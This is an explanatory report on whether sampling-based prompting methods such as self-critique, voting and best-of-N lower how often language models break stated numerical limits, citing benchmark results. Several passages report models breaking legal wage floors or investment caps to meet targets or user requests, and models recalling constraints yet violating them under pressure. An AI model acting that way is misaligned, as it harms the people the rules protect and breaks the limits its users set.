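# Whether sampling-based prompting makes language models respect explicit numerical constraints

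## What are explicit numerical constraints and sampling-based prompting?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a user directs it with a written request called a prompt. Many prompts include an explicit numerical constraint, which is a limit stated as a number, such as a spending cap, a word limit or a maximum number of items. An output either meets the constraint or breaks it. Language models sometimes break these constraints even when the prompt states them plainly.

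Sampling-based prompting is one family of remedies in which a developer calls the model more than once on the same request, then revises, combines or selects among the outputs, without retraining the model. It is not obvious how much this lowers the share of outputs that break the limit, or whether it can support a compliance guarantee. Such a guarantee is a justified claim that violations cannot occur, or that they occur no more often than a stated rate under stated conditions.

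### Kinds of numerical limit

Most stated limits take one of five forms:

- **Cap:** "Answer in at most 200 words."
- **Floor:** "Mention the product name at least 3 times."
- **Range:** "Write 450 to 500 words."
- **Exact count:** "Give exactly 5 bullet points."
- **Limit on a sum:** "The items in this order must cost no more than $500 in total."

A limit on a sum takes more work to check than a limit on a count. A checker can count bullet points directly, but the total of an order may be missing from the text or wrong, so the checker has to add up the lines.

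Much of the research on such limits uses a test set called IFEval. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, assembled 541 prompts from 25 types of "verifiable instruction", which a short deterministic program can check. *DIAL* (2026), a study of how to adjust how strongly a model follows instructions, still uses the set and reports scores for six model families. Fewer than half of the 25 types include a number. The others cover matters like avoiding commas or answering in a given language, so an IFEval score only partly measures how well a model respects numerical limits.

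A program of this kind, called a validator, is ordinary code that runs outside the model and computes whether an output meets the limit. A validator needs a counting rule, because "around 200 words" can't be checked until someone picks a tolerance, and a cap of 200 words leaves open whether an opening line such as "Sure, here it is" counts. Zhou and colleagues score each answer both strictly and loosely. The loose scoring repeats the check with the first or last line removed. They warn that this can pass an answer that breaks a word limit, an error called a false acceptance.

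In a hypothetical example, an assistant drafts purchase orders for an office. The prompt caps each order at $500, and 10% of single drafts exceed the cap, a figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

The $500 cap applies to one output and can be checked from the draft alone. A running limit applies to a total that builds up over many actions, such as money spent in a month or the number of times a system calls an outside tool. Running limits matter mostly for agents, systems that act, observe the effect and adjust. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model and a harness, the code that builds prompts, calls tools and keeps track of state. If the office also has a monthly budget of $5,000, eleven orders of $480 each meet the cap but together exceed the budget by $280, which inspecting any single order would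 not reveal.

### Why one prompt gives different answers

A model writes in pieces called tokens, each of them a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, go through the steps. The model takes in the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. A routine called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again with the longer text. The formula is

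p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature.

Greedy decoding, the simplest method, always takes the most probable token. Sampling instead draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with a probability of 10% is chosen in about one draw in ten. Temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable token. In a worked example with four candidate tokens whose scores stay fixed, Hydari and Iqbal find that the top candidate has a probability of 87% at a temperature of 0.5, 64% at 1 and 45% at 2.

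This is enough to produce a compliant and a non-compliant order from the same prompt. Suppose a draft has reached the words "desk lamps at $120 each, quantity" and the next token is the number. Four lamps cost $480 and five cost $600. If the model gives "4" a probability of 90% and "5" a probability of 10% at temperature 1, one draft in ten breaks the cap. By the formula above, the chance of "5" falls to about 1% at temperature 0.5 and rises to 25% at temperature 2. In real drafts, many tokens can affect whether the order stays under the cap, and the model conditions each one on the tokens before it.

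Lowering the temperature helps in this case only because the compliant token was already more likely. If the model had put 60% probability on "5", a temperature of 0.5 would raise the chance of a violation to 69%, and greedy decoding would break the cap every time. An error that the model repeats in most samples for the same prompt is systematic rather than random.

A temperature of zero, which services usually treat as greedy or nearly greedy decoding, does not guarantee identical outputs either. Servers process requests from many users together in batches. Hydari and Iqbal, drawing on work at Thinking Machines Lab, explain that the make-up of a batch can slightly change the scores computed for each token. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the text may then diverge. Similar instability appears with rules that involve no number. *Evaluating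 Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) cites work in which models switched between refusing and answering the same harmful request when only the random seed or the temperature changed.

### Four procedures

Sampling-based methods rely on variation between samples. If some drafts meet the cap and others do not, a system can try to return one that does. Four procedures cover most of the practice, and they differ in how they use the extra calls and in who or what checks whether a draft meets the limit.

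| Method | Procedure | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Self-critique | Draft an answer. Ask the same model to check it against the limit, then to revise it if needed. Repeat until the model reports no fault or the rounds run out. | The model |
| Majority voting | Draw several answers to the same prompt. Return the most frequent one. | Nobody; the count measures agreement |
| Best-of-N | Draw N answers. Score each. Return the one with the highest score. | Whatever does the scoring, a model or a validator |
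| Resampling until a check passes | Draw an answer. Check it. Return it if it passes; otherwise discard it and draw again, up to a set number of tries. | Normally a validator |

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known form of self-critique as a way to improve a model's first attempt without further training. The same model drafts, comments and revises, using a different prompt for each step. Each revision prompt also includes the earlier drafts and comments. The loop stops after a set number of rounds (at most four in the paper's experiments) or when the comments contain a signal that no more work is needed. Some later studies combine these steps. *MONICA* (2025), for example, tests a single prompt that tells the model to draft, critique and revise. In either version, the purchase-order assistant would add up its own order lines, and no external check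 would catch the error if it calculated $480 for an order that costs $600.

Majority voting is also called self-consistency. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed it at Google Research as a replacement for greedy decoding on problems where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They sampled 40 outputs per question and counted only the final answers. The method returns the answer a that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), where the term is 1 when sample i ends in a and 0 otherwise. It assumes that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the result more often than faulty ones do. Votes with fewer samples are also common; *MONICA* uses five.

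The procedure needs answers that can match. Wang and colleagues restrict it to problems whose answer comes from a fixed set, and *Semantic Voting* (2025) likewise limits it to tasks with exactly matching answers, such as arithmetic or multiple choice. Two purchase orders rarely match line for line, so a developer has to choose what to vote on, such as the number of lamps or whether a given draft is within the cap. A vote on the number of lamps doesn't check any draft against the $500 cap, which affects the result only through its influence on the individual drafts. In a vote on whether a draft is within the cap, the model itself does the checking, once in each sample.

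The results of best-of-N depend on the scorer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces the method to work from 2020 and 2022 that picked the response with the highest score from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) lists other options, including a majority vote and a trained verifier. For a numerical limit, a validator that gives 1 to drafts within the cap and 0 to the rest will find a compliant order whenever at least one of the N drafts is compliant. A reward model may instead score a well-written order for $600 higher than a plain one for $480. Drawing more samples raises the chance that a good answer is among them, but *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that this alone does not ensure the system selects it. If the scorer is flawed, a larger N can make the results worse,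 because the system has more chances to find an output that exploits the flaw.

In statistics, resampling until an output passes a check is called rejection sampling. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains that this method preserves the model's own distribution over compliant outputs, but that the number of draws needed to get one has no upper limit. A working system therefore sets a maximum number of tries and a fallback for when none succeeds, such as refusing the request or asking a person. A developer could replace the validator with a model, but the model would accept some outputs that violate the constraint.

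Constrained decoding is closely related to rejection sampling, but it works within a single generation, blocking at each token any continuation that would break the rule. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) explains that greedy constrained decoding enforces validity but distorts the model's distribution of outputs, while rejection sampling preserves the distribution but wastes computation on discarded drafts. Constrained decoding falls outside sampling-based prompting because it changes how the decoder picks tokens and needs only one draft.

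### What a violation rate counts

The violation rate is the share of cases that break the stated limit, so interpreting it requires knowing what counts as a case. A case can be a single constraint, a whole output or a whole run. A run is one execution of a task from start to finish and may contain many outputs.

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, give formulas for success per instruction and per prompt, and subtracting each from 1 turns it into a violation rate. Take m outputs with n limits each, and let sᵢⱼ be 1 if output i meets limit j and 0 if it does not. Then

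rate per constraint = 1 − (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

rate per output = 1 − (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ

The product in the second line is 1 only if the output meets every constraint, so a single violation makes the whole output count as a failure. If there are ten independent constraints and the model meets each one 98% of the time, it meets all ten in about 82% of outputs (0.98^10). The same texts then have a violation rate of 2% per constraint and about 18% per output.

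Harada and colleagues tested this multiplication on prompts with up to ten instructions, a mix of length limits, keywords and formatting rules. When they tested each instruction alone to get its success rate, the predicted share of fully compliant outputs at ten instructions was off by 34 percentage points on average. When they measured the rates with all ten instructions present, the error fell to 2 points. Multiplying is therefore a decent approximation only if the rates come from prompts with as many instructions as the ones they are meant to predict.

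A violation is more likely across a whole run than in a single order. If the purchase-order assistant drafts ten orders in a run and each has an independent 10% chance of exceeding $500, about 65% of runs contain at least one order over the cap. For the monthly budget, the run is the only unit that makes sense, because the $5,000 limit applies to the month's total spending.

The residual violation rate is the share of returned outputs that still violate a constraint with the method in use. It excludes drafts that the system discarded. It has to be reported alongside the share of requests that ended in a fallback, since an assistant that refused every request would have a residual violation rate of zero.

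## How often do models break a stated numerical limit, and why?

On a single attempt without checking, recent models break stated numerical limits in anywhere from 3% to nearly all cases. The rate depends mostly on the kind of limit and on what else the prompt asks for.

### Length limits

Exact lengths are among the hardest limits to meet. In *LIFEBENCH*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested 26 models from early 2025 or before on 10,800 prompts. They started with 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, such as answering a question or summarising a long document. They gave each task ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and for each length, three kinds of limit: exactly, at most and at least.

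Their results come as a score instead of a violation rate. If d is the difference between the actual and the requested length, divided by the requested length, an answer to an exact-length prompt scores

100 × exp(5d) if it is too short, and 100 × exp(−2d) if it is too long.

An answer that is 10% too long therefore scores 82, and one that is 10% too short scores 61. On exact lengths, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60. The best model, o3-mini, which writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, scored 75.4 and missed the target by an average of 13%. One-sided limits were easier: 19 models averaged above 90 on maximum lengths, and 6 did so on minimum lengths.

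Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, tested seven models on the exact-length part of the same test set. Only 1.7% to 4.6% of answers had exactly the requested length, so more than 95% broke the limit. Accepting near misses would lower that failure rate, but probably not by much if the margin were narrow, since GPT-4.1's answers missed the requested length by 22% on average.

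### Capacities, wages and prices

Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026), in *ConstraintBench*, gave six models 200 planning problems from ten fields, such as packing items into bins, dividing money among assets and scheduling staff. Each model answered once, without feedback or outside software, and a validator checked every constraint. The researchers had already solved each problem with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, so every violation occurred on a problem that had a valid solution.

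The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, broke at least one constraint in 35% of its answers, and the worst, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, in 55.5%. These figures include unreadable answers and violations of some non-numerical rules, such as "facilities C and D cannot both operate". Results varied more by type of problem than by model. On average, 85% of answers were valid for choosing where to open facilities, compared with 0.8% (one in 120) for assigning crews. In crew assignment, the hours given to each worker must satisfy coverage, workload and qualification rules together, though Tso and colleagues note that each is easy to satisfy alone.

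Some models do much better when the limit applies to a single action rather than to a running total of spending or tool calls. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models in simulated economic jobs, where they set wages, prices and trades by calling tools. About 35% of the 828 cases tested a numeric rule, such as a minimum wage, a price ceiling or a cap on how much of a fund could be in one risky asset. A program compared the figure in the tool call with the threshold. GLM-5 broke the rule in 2.7% of the actions it took and GPT-5.4 in 3.5%. Five other models broke it in 17.8% to 28.7% of their actions, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in 54.6%.

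### Many rules in one prompt

Real prompts often contain a dozen rules or more. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on prompts with 1 to 12 rules, drawn from 36 types that a program can check. Some types are numerical, such as a required number of sentences or paragraphs, and others are not, such as avoiding a letter. GPT-5.5 satisfied every rule in 64.2% of its answers, while Kimi K2.6, the lowest scorer, did so in 7.2%.

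Averaged over the models, the chance of satisfying any given rule in a prompt with k rules is close to

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

so each added rule makes all the others about 8% less likely to pass. At eight rules, models satisfy a given rule about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. Multiplying 41% by itself eight times would give less than 0.1%. The real figure is higher at least partly because the average mixes strong and weak models, and the strong ones supply most of the fully compliant answers.

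Models break numerical rules much more often when the prompt also contains other rules. They met a required number of sentences every time it was the only rule, but in only 54% of cases across all prompts. For a required number of paragraphs, the figure fell from 100% to 40%, while for a ban on a particular word it fell only from 98% to 90%. Vasileva also used a second, continuous measure of how close failed answers came. For example, an answer of 48 words when the prompt asks for 50 fails the check but gets 96% of the credit on this measure. Compliance fell most for rules with many such near misses as prompts grew longer. She takes this to mean that models understand these rules but fail to keep track of them while writing.

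*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested five models on short essays with up to 160 rules. Two rules were numerical, a word-count range and an exact number of paragraphs, and most of the others specified words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of its essays with ten rules, in 23.8% with forty, and in none of its 160 essays with eighty.

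Four of Eliav's five models obeyed all ten rules in more than 70% of essays, while the average in Vasileva's tests was below 4% with only nine. The two studies tested partly different models, but the gap is probably due mainly to the kind of rule. Including a given word takes one decision, whereas a sentence count depends on the whole text. A developer therefore can't predict the violation rate from the number of rules alone.

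The table gives single-attempt violation rates with the unit that each study counted.

| Study | Task | Models | Sample | Unit | Violation rate, best to worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and Lee | Exact length, 16 to 8,192 words | 7 | Exact-length part of LIFEBench | Output | 95.4% to 98.3% |
| Tso and colleagues | Planning with capacities and other constraints | 6 | 200 problems | Output | 35.0% to 55.5% |
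| Ling and colleagues | Numeric rules in economic decisions | 8 | About 290 cases, three runs each | Action taken | 2.7% to 54.6% |
| Vasileva | 1 to 12 rules | 15 | About 314,000 rule checks in all | Output | 35.8% to 92.8% |
| Vasileva | Same prompts | 15 | Same | Constraint | 20.2% to 84.5% |
| Eliav | 10 rules | 5 | 160 essays per model | Output | 6.2% to 41.2% |
| Eliav | 40 rules | 5 | 160 essays per model | Output | 68.8% to 90.6% |

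### Do newer models do better?

The clearest evidence that newer models comply more often comes from Vasileva, who ran several generations on the same prompts. Among OpenAI's models, the share of fully compliant answers rose from 18.8% for GPT-5.2 to 23.2% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 64.2% for GPT-5.5. Among Anthropic's, it rose from 17.3% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 31.6% for Claude 4.6 Opus and 49.6% for Claude 4.7 Opus, although Sonnet is a cheaper tier than Opus. Full compliance fell below 50% when a prompt had two rules for GPT-5.2, but not until seven for GPT-5.5.

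Improvement between model versions is less clear in planning. Tso and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 gave valid answers to 49% of problems, compared with 50.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The newer model also had more technical errors, such as failed calls and unreadable output (13 versus 5). Excluding those errors, Opus 4.6 scored 52.4% and Opus 4.5 scored 51.8%. Model size and price also matter: GPT-5.4-mini broke numeric rules six times as often as GPT-5.4 in the economic cases.

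Reasoning before answering seems to help models meet length requirements. In a test of 175 prompts, Xie and Lee found that o4-mini, a reasoning model, hit the exact length 46.9% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 9.7% of the time when given only the plain instruction. The newest models in these studies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, still often break limits when a prompt contains enough of them.

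### Miscounting and faulty arithmetic

The most obvious explanation is that the model miscounts. To stop at 200 words, it has to track how many it has written, but its usual output contains no running count. Zhang and colleagues identify this as a core bottleneck, because the models they studied could not accurately recognise the length of their own text.

Xie and Lee tested counting directly by giving 11 models sentences of one to ten units (words in English, characters in Chinese) and asking how many each contained. They used 100 sentences at each length in each language. In Chinese, average accuracy fell from 99% at one character to 60% at five and 10% at ten. In English, it was below 20% at ten words. The models may count better than these results suggest, because the question asked for the number of "tokens", which a model could reasonably take in the technical sense.

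Xie and Lee's main experiment is more convincing. If miscounting causes length violations, giving the model a visible counter should remove many of them. They told models to print a marker before every word showing how many words were left, counting down from the target to zero. The model then only had to subtract one from the last marker. A script deleted the markers before measuring the length.

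On free English text of 1 to 1,000 words, the share of outputs with exactly the right length rose from 1.9% to 94.2% for GPT-4.1 and from 0.7% to 86.8% for DeepSeek-V3. The gain was smaller on harder tasks. On the 175 prompts mentioned above, which ask for things like advice or code, GPT-4.1's share rose from below 30% to above 95% according to the paper's abstract, but from 9.7% to 74.9% according to its results table. On the exact-length prompts from Zhang and colleagues, which run up to 8,192 words, GPT-4.1's share rose from 4.5% to 39.1%.

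Such large jumps are hard to explain if the models were ignoring the length. But the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the counter, because the countdown prompt also contains detailed rules, a worked example and a list of typical mistakes, and no comparison group received those without the markers. The method also has drawbacks. On the 175 prompts, a model acting as judge rated GPT-4.1's countdown answers lower, at 4.06 against 4.84. On free text, o4-mini hit the target more often with the markers, but its average deviation rose from 4% to 48% because it sometimes refused or stopped after the first few markers.

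Doing arithmetic correctly is a separate problem from counting. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) reviews research on elementary number skills and tests GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3. One test set covers operations such as adding, comparing and converting whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. On numbers of ordinary length, the models gave exactly the right answer 77% to 93% of the time. On longer numbers, accuracy fell to 40% for GPT-5.4, 50% for Claude and 63% for Gemini with minimal reasoning.

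Letting Gemini reason at length raised its accuracy on long numbers to 85% but used about 21 times as many tokens per request. Its accuracy on numbers of ordinary length fell from 92.5% to 86.4%.

A second test embeds the arithmetic in ordinary text, which is closer to the case of the $500 cap because few purchase orders involve long numbers or scientific notation. GPT-5.4 was right 84.8% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 73.2%. A model that calculates $450 for an order that costs $480 has made a mistake but still meets the cap, so these error rates are not violation rates. A mistake leads to a violation only when it makes an order over the cap appear to be within it, which is most likely for orders close to the limit.

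Ni attributes part of the problem to how models split text. A model may receive 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9". It may then treat 9.11 as larger because 11 is larger than 9. If so, the model will tend to repeat the mistake whenever the same numbers appear.

### Recalling a limit and breaking it anyway

Miscounting can't explain a violation when the model could easily have checked the figure. A model can sometimes repeat the limit correctly and still break it. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) introduces DriftBench, a test that measures this. The test uses multi-turn conversations about a research plan, so its results are not single-attempt rates, and only some of its constraints are numerical.

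He wrote 38 research briefs across 24 scientific fields. Each has five to eight hard constraints, 234 in total, and three to five forbidden moves. Seven models turned the briefs into proposals under four conditions:

- The model writes one proposal and stops.
- The user says "Continue" for six turns.
- The user asks over six turns for something more novel, a stronger design or an extra component.
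- The user applies the same pressure, with two pauses in which the model reviews the brief.

After each of the first five turns, the model was asked in a side conversation to restate the objective, the constraints and the forbidden moves. Its answer never entered the main conversation. The brief remained visible throughout, so this tested whether the model could still find and reproduce the constraints while its proposal was departing from them, rather than whether it could remember them.

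Another model then scored how well the final proposal kept to the constraints, from 0 to 4. Kruthof counts a run as "knows-but-violates" if the last restatement was at least 80% accurate and the proposal scored below 4. Every complete final restatement passed the 80% mark, so restating the constraints was almost never the obstacle. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the knows-but-violates rate under pressure ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, it ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%.

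The average mark depends heavily on the judge, but both judges gave lower marks under pressure than for a single proposal, and by similar amounts. With Claude as the judge, the average fell from 3.77 to 3.45. It was 3.66 in the runs where the user only said "Continue", which suggests that the requests in the pressure runs lowered the marks more than the length of the conversation did.

The rate also counts constraints that a proposal only stretched. The Claude judge gave 91% of the knows-but-violates runs a 3, the grade for a stretch. A numerical limit can't be stretched in this way, so the headline rates don't measure how often models break such limits.

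Kruthof's check against human raters is more useful for that purpose. Raters who did not know the model or the condition scored 110 proposals, with three labels for each constraint. In the 109 usable runs, they found an outright violation in 7.7% of single proposals and 36.6% of those written under pressure. The judge was much more lenient, giving a score of 2 or lower to only 5 of the 30 proposals in which raters found a violation. It cleared 77 of the 79 others. In a comparison of 486 individual constraints, raters marked 27 as violated and the judge marked none. A program that relied on such a judge would accept most of the violations.

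Kruthof also wrote programs to check 104 of the 234 constraints. These checks agreed with the judge in 96.3% of comparisons, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This can happen when almost every item gets the same label, so the high percentage is weak evidence that the judge can spot violations.

He does not propose a mechanism. Plausibly, the model gives the latest request more weight than the original brief. A request to "add one more component" tends to produce a larger plan, and a larger plan is more likely to break a limit on cost or time.

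The economic cases show the same conflict with numbers that a program can check. Ling and colleagues wrote three versions of each case: the agent has only a performance goal, the user asks it to break the rule, or another party, such as a manager, pushes it to. When the user asked them to exceed the cap on a single holding, none of the eight models did so. When given only a target for returns, GPT-5.4-mini exceeded the cap in 92% of its trades and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in 94%. Evidently, those two models could recognise the violation when the request drew attention to it.

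The pattern was reversed for the minimum wage. Most models nearly always stayed at or above it when they had only a cost goal, but they went below it in 44% to 100% of their actions when the user asked for a lower wage. Those cases are weaker evidence of how models use a numerical limit, because the model has to choose between the user's request and the law.

Ling and colleagues then ran agents for 30 periods to test whether a goal alone could cause violations. The target stayed fixed in one version and became harder every ten periods in the other. In the wage task, the last target was 2,200 yuan a month, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five of the eight models then paid an illegal wage in 47% to 100% of their decisions, while no model did so with the fixed target. In the investment task, the average violation rate rose from 0% in the first ten periods to 87.5% in the next ten, when no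 permitted trade could meet the target. GPT-5.4, which had exceeded the cap in only 2% of the separate cases with a return target, exceeded it every time.

The rules and calculations were the same in both versions, so arithmetic can't explain the difference. The target could no longer be met within the limit, and most models broke the limit to reach the target. A developer who tests only cases where the two are compatible will miss these violations.

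### Insensitivity to the number

A third possible cause is that the number has little effect on the output. Suppose the office lowers its cap on purchase orders from $500 to $300. A model that treats the cap as a general hint to be frugal may draft much the same orders as before. Its violation rate will then rise, although its arithmetic is no worse. To test for this, a researcher has to change only the number in the prompt.

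Zhang and colleagues did this for length by pairing each task with all ten lengths. Most models followed short lengths reasonably well but did much worse beyond some point, often because they stopped too early. Past that point, asking for more words no longer added a matching amount of text. The models may be insensitive to the requested number, but they may also be unable to write that much. Almost none reached their vendors' advertised maximum output, and some wrongly responded that they could not do the task.

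A model can stay under a word cap without responding to it. For example, a 400-word answer satisfies a cap of 512 words and every higher cap in the test. This may partly explain why GPT-4o averages 97.0 on caps but only 49.1 on exact lengths. A test of whether a model responds to a cap has to set the cap below the length the model would write without one.

A model that often backs away from suspicious requests can also have a low violation rate without comparing any figure with the threshold. When users asked for a wage below the minimum, GLM-5 took no action in 71% of cases. Its violation rate is 17% if those cases count as compliant, but Ling and colleagues leave them out, which gives 57%. They kept the threshold fixed across the three versions of each case, so their results can't show whether GLM-5 would have acted differently under a different threshold.

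### Chance errors and systematic errors

Repeated sampling can only work if a given prompt sometimes yields a compliant sample, and a violation rate averaged over many prompts doesn't show whether it does. A rate of 50% could mean that every prompt fails half the time, or that half the prompts fail every time. Most of these studies don't provide the data to distinguish these cases. Vasileva and Ni both set the temperature to zero, and Tso and colleagues took one answer per problem. Identifying the causes of violations therefore requires some inference.

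Small counting errors seem mostly random. A model aiming for 200 words without an exact count will sometimes write 195 and sometimes 204, so an occasional draft will be right. At long lengths, models tend to stop early, and a model that falls far short on every draft is making a systematic error. The countdown method also has a bias. Xie and Lee found that 87% of its remaining failures were one word or character short because the model had fused a marker with the unit that followed it.

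Arithmetic probably produces both errors that vary from draft to draft and errors that recur. Ni calls failures of numeracy "systematic and structural" and notes that they depend on the length and format of the numbers. This is good evidence that some inputs are harder than others, but weaker evidence that a model repeats the same wrong answer to the same sum, which only repeated samples at a normal temperature could show. A slip in one of several additions may vary between drafts, whereas a misreading of 9.11 is more likely to recur.

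Violations caused by a competing goal are the most likely to be systematic. When a user asked for a wage below the minimum, o3-mini complied with the request in 100% of its actions across three runs of every case. When the same model had only a cost goal, it went below the minimum in 3% of its actions. At rates this close to 0% or 100%, chance has little effect on the outcome. If a model doesn't adjust its output to the stated number, its violations are systematic whenever its usual output is well beyond the limit. For example, if its orders usually cost between $450 and $550, some will exceed a $500 cap, but all will exceed a $300 cap.

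Taking more samples helps little when a prompt has a long list of rules, much as with a systematic error, even if each failure is a matter of chance. Vasileva found that failures of different rules in the same answer were only weakly related, with an average correlation of 0.07, so a draft that follows every rule on a long list is very rare. Majority voting also selects any error that appears in most samples.

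## Does asking the model to check its own answer reduce violations?

Self-critique reduces violations when the model can check its answer in small written steps, but otherwise it changes little and sometimes makes the results worse. Few studies have tested it on numerical limits alone, so most of the evidence comes from maths questions, planning problems and prompts that mix numerical rules with other kinds of rules.

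### What one round does

For self-critique to help, the model has to notice a violation and then fix it. It also has to leave compliant answers alone, because a needless revision can break a limit that the draft had met. Five quantities describe one round:

- **v** is the violation rate before the round.
- **d** is the share of violating drafts that the model flags (detection).
- **r** is the share of flagged violations that the revision fixes (repair).
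- **f** is the share of compliant drafts that the model flags by mistake (false alarms).
- **b** is the chance that a needless revision breaks the limit.

The violation rate after the round is

v′ = v(1 − d·r) + (1 − v)·f·b

where v(1 − d·r) covers the old violations that survive and (1 − v)·f·b covers the new ones that the revision causes.

Suppose the purchase-order assistant drafts 1,000 orders and 10% of them exceed the $500 cap. The rates below are invented for illustration. Of the 100 orders over the cap, the model flags 60 (d = 60%) and fixes 42 of those (r = 70%), leaving 58. Of the 900 compliant orders, it flags 45 (f = 5%) and pushes 9 of those over the cap (b = 20%). That makes 67 violations, so the violation rate falls from 10% to 6.7%.

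With the same four rates, a model that starts with a 1% violation rate ends at about 1.6%, because there are few violations to fix and many compliant orders that the model can wrongly change. A round of self-critique adds more violations than it removes when the starting rate is below f·b / (d·r + f·b), which is 2.3% here.

If the four rates stayed constant, a second round would lower the assistant's violation rate to 4.8%, and further rounds would bring it closer to 2.3%. In practice the gains probably shrink faster, since the model mostly failed to detect or couldn't fix the violations left after one round. If it misses the same 40 orders every time, the violation rate can't fall below 4%.

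### Redrawing until the model accepts

Instead of revising a draft, a system can discard any draft that the model rejects and draw a new one. Let a be the rate of false acceptance, meaning the share of violating drafts that the model accepts, and let c be the share of compliant drafts that it accepts. The share of accepted drafts that break the limit is then

v·a / (v·a + (1 − v)·c)

The model wrongly accepts 40% of the 100 orders over the cap (40 orders) and correctly accepts 95% of the 900 compliant ones (855 orders). So 40 of the 895 accepted orders, or 4.5%, still break the cap.

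Allowing more tries doesn't improve this figure, because the system returns the first draft that passes, and every draft goes through the same unreliable check. Extra tries only make it less likely that the system runs out of attempts and uses its fallback.

The 4.5% figure also depends on every prompt having the same 10% violation rate. If a prompt produces orders over the cap in 90% of drafts, the formula gives a violation rate of 79% after the check. The check therefore removes a smaller share of violations on prompts that produce them more often.

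### Early results

In 2023, several papers reported that models could improve their own answers substantially by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that some of these gains depended on using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model never changed an answer that was already correct. In the formula, this sets f to zero and d to 100%.

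In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, two rounds of revision with the answer key raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from 75.8% to 89.7%. When they replaced the model's revisions with random guesses among the remaining options, accuracy still reached 87.9%.

Without the answer key, two rounds of self-critique lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy to 41.8% on those questions and from 75.9% to 74.7% on school maths problems. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on a sample of 200 maths problems. Only 4.5% of its first answers were wrong, so there were few errors to fix and many correct answers that a revision could spoil.

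These questions have right and wrong answers but no stated limits. Huang and colleagues also ran a test closer to constraint following, in which the model writes a text that includes 20 to 30 given concepts. Madaan and colleagues, who introduced Self-Refine, had reported a large gain from self-critique on this task, but their first prompt did not explicitly ask for every concept. With that prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 53.0% of the concepts at first and 61.1% after self-critique, which took seven calls. When Huang and colleagues added the requirement to the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% in a single call, and self-critique then lowered coverage to 75.1%. A developer should therefore state the limit plainly in the first prompt before measuring what self-critique adds.

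*LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM* (Ferraz, Mehta et al., 2024) tested self-critique on prompts with several constraints. The tests ran Mistral 7B, a small open model, on IFEval and on RealInstruct, a set of 302 requests from real users. The baseline prompt already told the model to follow all the constraints. Adding the self-critique method, Self-Refine, raised the share of fully compliant answers by 0.4 percentage points on RealInstruct and lowered it by 0.6 points on IFEval.

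Their own method, DeCRIM, splits the request into a list of constraints, has a critic check them one at a time and asks the model to revise if any check fails. When Mistral did all of this itself, the share of compliant answers fell by 1.6 points on RealInstruct and did not change on IFEval. The results improved with better critics:

| Who lists the constraints | Who checks them | RealInstruct | IFEval |
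|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| Mistral | Mistral, trained on GPT-4-Turbo's judgements | +3.7 | +0.7 |
| Correct list supplied | Mistral | +1.7 | +2.2 |
| Correct list supplied | Mistral, trained on GPT-4-Turbo's judgements | +5.6 | +4.8 |
| Correct list supplied | GPT-4 | not tested | +8.1 |

Ferraz and colleagues also measured how well different critics spot unmet constraints. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed violations and false alarms. Mistral scored 21.9 before training and 39.5 after. GPT-4-Turbo scored 65.5, and two groups of human annotators scored 66.9 and 75.9. Mistral could identify few of its own violations, so it is unsurprising that it failed to improve its answers.

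### How reliable is the model's own check?

A critic can fail by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting right ones. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, measured both errors for GPT-4 on four kinds of problem:

- **Game of 24:** combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make exactly 24.
- **Graph colouring:** colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match.
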